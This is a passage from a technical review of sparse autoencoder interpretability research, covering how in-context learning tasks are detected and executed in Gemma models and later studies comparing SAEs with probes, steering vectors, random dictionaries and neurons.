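Two tasks, person_profession and present_simple_gerund, showed unusually weak links, which the team left for later investigation. For person_profession, the cause could be that detection is split across several features. If one feature responds to journalists and others respond to other professions, the others still work after the strongest is removed. For present_simple_gerund, the passages that most strongly activate the detection feature are nearly all phrases such as "by sending" and "by following". The feature may therefore respond to phrases that express means, and contribute little when the prompt lists bare verb forms.

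The experiment shows in outline how detection leads to execution. For most of the tasks, detection features contribute to execution features through attention and MLP layers. The experiment does not explain how detection features form, since most of that process must take place in or below the layers that the search left out. It also does not explain how execution shapes the output, because the team did not study the later layers in depth.

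The scheme also depends on the project's stated assumption that in-context learning works by recognising a task the model already knows. A task the model had to learn from the prompt might have no such features.

### How examples combine

In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how several examples produce one task representation. They studied attention heads instead of SAEs, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. They computed a separate function vector for each prompt instead of averaging over many prompts. Then they blocked attention so that the last token could attend only to the query and one example, which gave a separate vector for each example.

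A weighted sum of the single-example vectors closely matched the vector for the full prompt, with a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.925. Adding this sum to a zero-shot prompt recovered most of the full vector's effect. This is consistent with the MATS project's account, in which each completed example activates detection features that then contribute to execution at the arrow, but it doesn't confirm that SAE features carry the contributions.

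The attention weight an example receives depends on how clearly it shows which rule applies. Wang and colleagues built prompts in which two-thirds of the examples fitted more than one rule, as "A → A" fits both copying and capitalising. In a present-to-past task with ten examples, the three unambiguous ones received 32% of the attention when examples could not exchange information, close to their share of the prompt, and 61% when they could. Further interventions showed that the improvement in the function vector came most consistently from changes in where the heads attend, and less reliably from changes in the content they carry.

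Kharlapenko and colleagues held attention patterns fixed in the MATS experiment, so they could not measure any influence that detection features have on which examples the arrow token attends to. If the features do have such an influence, the link between detection and execution is stronger than they measured.

### How features affect the output

The most relevant work on the output side is *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* by Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026). They studied layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with three types of SAE and four in-context tasks: copying a sequence, matching words to labels, applying invented rules, and translating words. For each task, they selected features that were active just before the answer in at least 90% of prompts, which gave 4 to 78 features.

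They then switched off each set of features on prompts that the model had answered correctly. Accuracy fell from 100% to between 17.9% and 95.7% across the 12 combinations of task and SAE. Switching off equally large sets of other features with similar activity left average accuracy between 92.1% and 98.7%, and in every combination accuracy fell further with the selected features than with these controls. These tests used a different model and different SAEs from those of the MATS project, and they show that small sets of SAE features can matter a great deal to in-context learning.

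Some of these features recurred across tasks, whereas most of the MATS features were specific to one. The selection rules may explain the difference, since requiring a feature to be active on nearly every prompt favours general features and cleaning on the loss of one task favours specialised ones.

Hoang and colleagues also tested whether each feature always pushes the output the same way. They removed each feature in up to 64 contexts and compared the resulting changes in the logits, the model's scores for every possible next token. Of the 239 features selected for the in-context tasks, only three pushed consistently in one direction. Another three had effects confined to a few dimensions, 74 had diffuse effects, and 159 fitted none of the patterns the method can classify. Consistent directions were also rare among features for a city's country, appearing in 25 of the 10,632 with enough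 data.

Diffuse effects are consistent with the idea of execution features. An antonym feature should favour "cold" after "hot" and "small" after "big", so its effect on the output has to change with the query. Researchers can add the same direction at the arrow each time, and later layers can turn it into different answers. This means researchers can't identify an execution feature's role from its direct effect on the vocabulary. It is still unclear how those later layers combine the feature with the query to carry out the task.

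*Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics* (Xu, 2026) reports a less favourable result for SAEs in a much simpler setting. Xu trained small transformers to find and add the marked numbers in a sequence of 32 tokens, keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number. Of several hundred SAE features, three to five correlated strongly with the structure of the task, such as how many numbers were marked. Setting these features to zero barely lowered accuracy, and the effect was negligible once the model had learned the task. Xu concluded that the features capture side information, while the addition takes place across a low-dimensional space that the SAE doesn't break into separate parts.

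These models learned one synthetic task through changes to their weights, so the experiment doesn't test in-context learning. Xu also picked features by correlation, while the MATS team picked theirs by their effect on the loss and then tested some by removing them. The result is mainly a reason for caution about the project's first kind of evidence, the passages on which a feature is most active, because a feature can track a task closely and still contribute almost nothing to the model's performance on it.

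## Later comparisons of sparse autoencoders with simpler methods

While the MATS team was finishing its paper, other researchers were comparing SAEs with simpler tools, and the SAEs often did worse. How much this undermines the project depends on what one claims for SAEs. The most ambitious claim is that SAE features are the concepts the model actually computes with. A practical claim is that SAEs beat simpler tools at jobs such as detecting a concept or steering a model. A more modest claim is that they help researchers notice structure they weren't looking for. An SAE could fail at the practical jobs and still be useful for discovery, so each study below counts mainly against the claim it tested.

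### Detecting a known concept

One of the negative results came from the Google DeepMind team that had trained Gemma Scope. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, with Conmy and Nanda among the co-authors, reported on an attempt to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. The usual tool for this is a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the entries of an activation vector x,

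score(x) = w · x + b

and answers "harmful" if the score is high enough. Researchers learn w and b from labelled examples. An SAE probe applies the same formula to the activations of a few SAE features. The team expected SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe can exploit any accidental difference between the harmful and harmless training examples, while a probe on a few meaningful features has less room to do so.

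They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. Some of the harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, text meant to get a model to comply with a harmful request, and the jailbreaks in the test did not appear in training. Other test prompts quoted a harmful request but asked only for something innocent, such as repeating the request in capitals.

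Linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. A probe on a single SAE feature could not fit even the training examples. Probes on about 20 features fitted them and did well on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the new kinds. The SAEs had not been trained on real chat responses, so the team fine-tuned them on chat data, which closed about half the gap. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse on new prompts than probes on the original activations, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost some of the relevant information.

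This is good evidence against the practical claim, at least for harmful intent, but weaker evidence about whether SAE features are the model's true units. Smith and colleagues pointed out that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the SAE could be working as intended while the linear probe mixes many concepts.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), with Nanda again a co-author, made a broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They then tested whether adding SAE probes to a set of five ordinary probing methods improved performance. For each dataset, they chose the method with the best validation score and measured its performance on separate test data. SAE probes were chosen for 14 datasets, but adding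 them slightly lowered average test performance.

SAE probes gave no improvement on average when examples were scarce, when one answer was much rarer than the other, or when some labels were wrong, although in theory they should have helped more when the data were poor. On eight datasets whose test prompts differed from the training prompts, for example because they were in another language, SAE probes often generalised worse than logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe.

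### Steering towards a known concept

SAE results in steering were worse at first, but later work improved them. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) took 500 concepts for each of four layers across Gemma 2 2B and 9B from the automatically generated labels of Gemma Scope features. They tried to make the models include each concept in answers to unrelated instructions. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that ignores the concept scores 0 however fluent it is.

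They also tested detection, measured by the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The averages over the four layers were:

| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
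| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Most of the SAEs' deficit in detection came from the features' labels, since choosing the feature with labelled examples nearly removed it. Choosing features this way did not improve steering. Linear probes were among the best detectors but steered even worse than SAE features, so a direction that detects a concept evidently does not always produce that concept when used for steering.

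Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) used this distinction in their reply, *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. They amplified each feature on a neutral prompt, "In my experience," and measured how strongly this promoted the words that the feature's direction favours. When they kept only features that scored high on this test, the steering scores at two layers of Gemma 2 9B were 0.546 and 0.470, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 for SAEs in AxBench. In AxBench, LoRA had scored 0.602 and 0.580 at these layers, and prompting had scored more than 1.07 at both.

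The filter accounts for only part of the improvement. Without it, Arad and colleagues already scored 0.293 and 0.387, presumably because they applied the steering differently. The filtered averages also appear to cover only concepts whose features passed the filter, whereas the other methods were tested on every concept.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They kept up to 50 of the best matches per site and chose a steering strength for each feature separately. On several sites, the features steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline but worse than prompting. This shows that well-chosen features can steer a model, but it doesn't show that an SAE has a good feature for every concept. The method also uses labelled data, and not needing labels is one of the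 main attractions of SAEs.

These replies support the MATS project's approach. The team chose features by their effect on labelled examples of each task, not by automatic labels, so the weak AxBench scores don't directly apply to its results. Arad and colleagues' proposed filter might miss an execution feature, because it selects features that promote a fixed set of words, while the words an execution feature promotes depend on the query.

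### Random directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs find true units by using artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. About 20 directions were active at a time. Some were common and most were rare, as seems to be true in real models. An SAE can evidently reconstruct activations fairly well without finding most of the true directions, since four types of SAE each accounted for about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones, and the best recovered 43%.

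Nobody knows the true directions in a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues next compared trained SAEs with partly random ones in Gemma 2 2B. In one version, they fixed the dictionary at random directions and trained only the encoder. In a softer version, they also trained the dictionary directions but kept each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

The softer version nearly matched ordinary SAEs, scoring 0.87 against their 0.90 for how well a language model could describe the features, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. A successful edit, for example, makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it says Parisians speak.

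These directions are only partly random. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point has a perpendicular component of length 0.6, and training can set the direction of that component freely. The fully fixed dictionary is a stricter control. It explained 58% of the variance, against 85% for the trained SAE, and scored 0.57–0.62 in causal editing, against 0.72–0.74, although it matched the trained SAE in one of the probing comparisons. Training therefore improves the dictionary, but a respectable score on these tests can't establish that its features are ones the model itself uses. Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on the method.

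*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses similar controls to test the benchmarks themselves. Besides 35 trained SAEs, its synthetic experiments include SAEs with random weights, one with a shuffled dictionary, and a perfect "oracle" that has the true directions.

### Neurons

Marks and colleagues found that SAE circuits need far fewer nodes than circuits of neurons, which was part of the case for SAE circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons used the wrong neurons. An MLP expands its input into a long list of hidden activations, applies a non-linear function to each, and mixes the results into an output the size of the residual stream. Earlier work treated the entries of that output as the neurons, while Arora and colleagues used the hidden activations. Because the non-linear function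 acts on these one at a time, there is some reason to expect each to have its own role.

On subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, this change alone made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller. The team then made them as sparse and faithful as circuits built from SAE features by improving the estimate of each neuron's importance. To do this, they replaced the model's non-linear operations with linear approximations and computed the slope once, instead of averaging it over ten points. About 100 neurons were then enough to control the verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect faithfulness.

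Neurons also need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error, but they don't make a circuit easy to read. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method returned 257 neurons, and the researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. One neuron, active on "is" before a state capital, could switch the model's answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. This behavior resembles that of the MATS project's execution features.

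Neither of these tasks is in-context learning, and many features seemed to contribute to the MATS circuits, so neurons may work less well for in-context learning. But finding a small, faithful circuit of SAE features is no longer evidence that those features are closer to the model's true units than its neurons are.

### The comparisons missing from the project

Kharlapenko and colleagues compared cleaning only with the original task vectors and with other methods that use the same SAE dictionary. The comparisons can therefore show that cleaning is a good way to use an SAE's dictionary, but not that the dictionary is better than another. The baselines did not include a random dictionary or the model's neurons.

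A random dictionary would be the more informative control for cleaning, because cleaning optimises the same loss that the team used to judge it. One could fix a dictionary at random directions, train an encoder for it, and run cleaning on the same tasks. If cleaning found 5 to 15 random directions that lowered the loss as much as the SAE features did, one could infer little about the SAE from the low loss. Random directions did moderately well in the causal-editing test of Korznikov and colleagues, which also trains a selection of features.

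Other evidence from the project would be harder to reproduce with a random dictionary. Feature 11618 is active before antonyms in ordinary web text, and adding it to a prompt makes the model produce antonyms. A random dictionary might contain a feature with one of these properties, but it seems much less likely to contain, for most of the tasks, a feature with both properties for that task.

Neurons would be a natural baseline for the circuits because they could directly replace the transcoder features, which also describe what an MLP does. They are less suited to decomposing a task vector, because the residual stream also contains the output of attention heads. A fair comparison would have to keep some other description of attention, because much of the link between detection and execution runs through it.

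### Using SAEs for discovery

The MATS paper went online in April 2025, a month after the DeepMind update. Its abstract calls the usefulness of SAEs for open questions "unclear" and then says that the work demonstrates their effectiveness. Conmy and Nanda co-wrote both documents, which are compatible because the paper uses SAEs to study a mechanism that nobody fully understood, whereas the update tested them on a concept that the researchers had chosen and labelled beforehand. Smith and colleagues deprioritised fundamental research on SAEs but expected them to remain useful for exploring puzzling behaviour. They had also stopped expecting current SAEs to reveal a canonical set of true concepts, and doubted whether one exists. The MATS paper's claim of effectiveness is still a strong one, given that it has no baseline from outside the SAE toolkit.

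SAEs also need to be compared with simpler methods when they are used for discovery. SAE probes helped Smith and colleagues notice that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, but they conceded that they could plausibly have found this without SAEs, given more time. Kantamneni and colleagues likewise found that simple methods could match SAEs at exposing faults in datasets.

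In December 2025, the DeepMind team was more specific about when to use SAEs. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* called them "a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery" but recommended building a dataset when there is a clear thing to study. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda similarly said that SAEs are good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses but do worse than probes and steering vectors when the concept is known.

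The MATS project falls on both sides of this boundary. The team knew its tasks in advance and had labelled pairs for each, and the plain task vector could already make Gemma produce antonyms without an SAE. The detection features are a better example of discovery because the team found them through a circuit search. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also calls for baseline comparisons for new methods and falsifiable predictions for new explanations. Cleaning is a method, and the project did not compare it with the most important baselines. The team's account of detection and execution predicted that removing a detection feature would weaken the matching execution feature, and this held for most tasks.

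A simpler method did fall short in one case, where the raw average at the output tokens seldom had an effect until the team cleaned it. But a vector trained on the loss without an SAE might have worked as well.

### The standing of SAEs in 2026

Google DeepMind was still supplying SAEs to other researchers at the end of 2025. For *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs and transcoders for all layers of five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Their paper, dated 16 September 2025, cites a surge of work using SAEs to study models' inner workings and the circuits behind multi-step behaviour. Google DeepMind announced the collection on 19 December 2025 and hoped that researchers would use it to debug unexpected behaviour and audit AI agents.

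By 2026, SAEs had become one established tool among several at Anthropic. On 7 May 2026 the company presented a method for turning a model's activations into text. Its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that SAEs and attribution graphs, a form of circuit diagram, have "taught us a great deal" but "don't speak for themselves". The May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a series of informal research notes, addressed how to choose features for steering and reported that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour. In the June issue, a note from Anthropic's fellows programme called SAEs "a valuable tool" and introduced a variant that works with averages over whole turns of a conversation.
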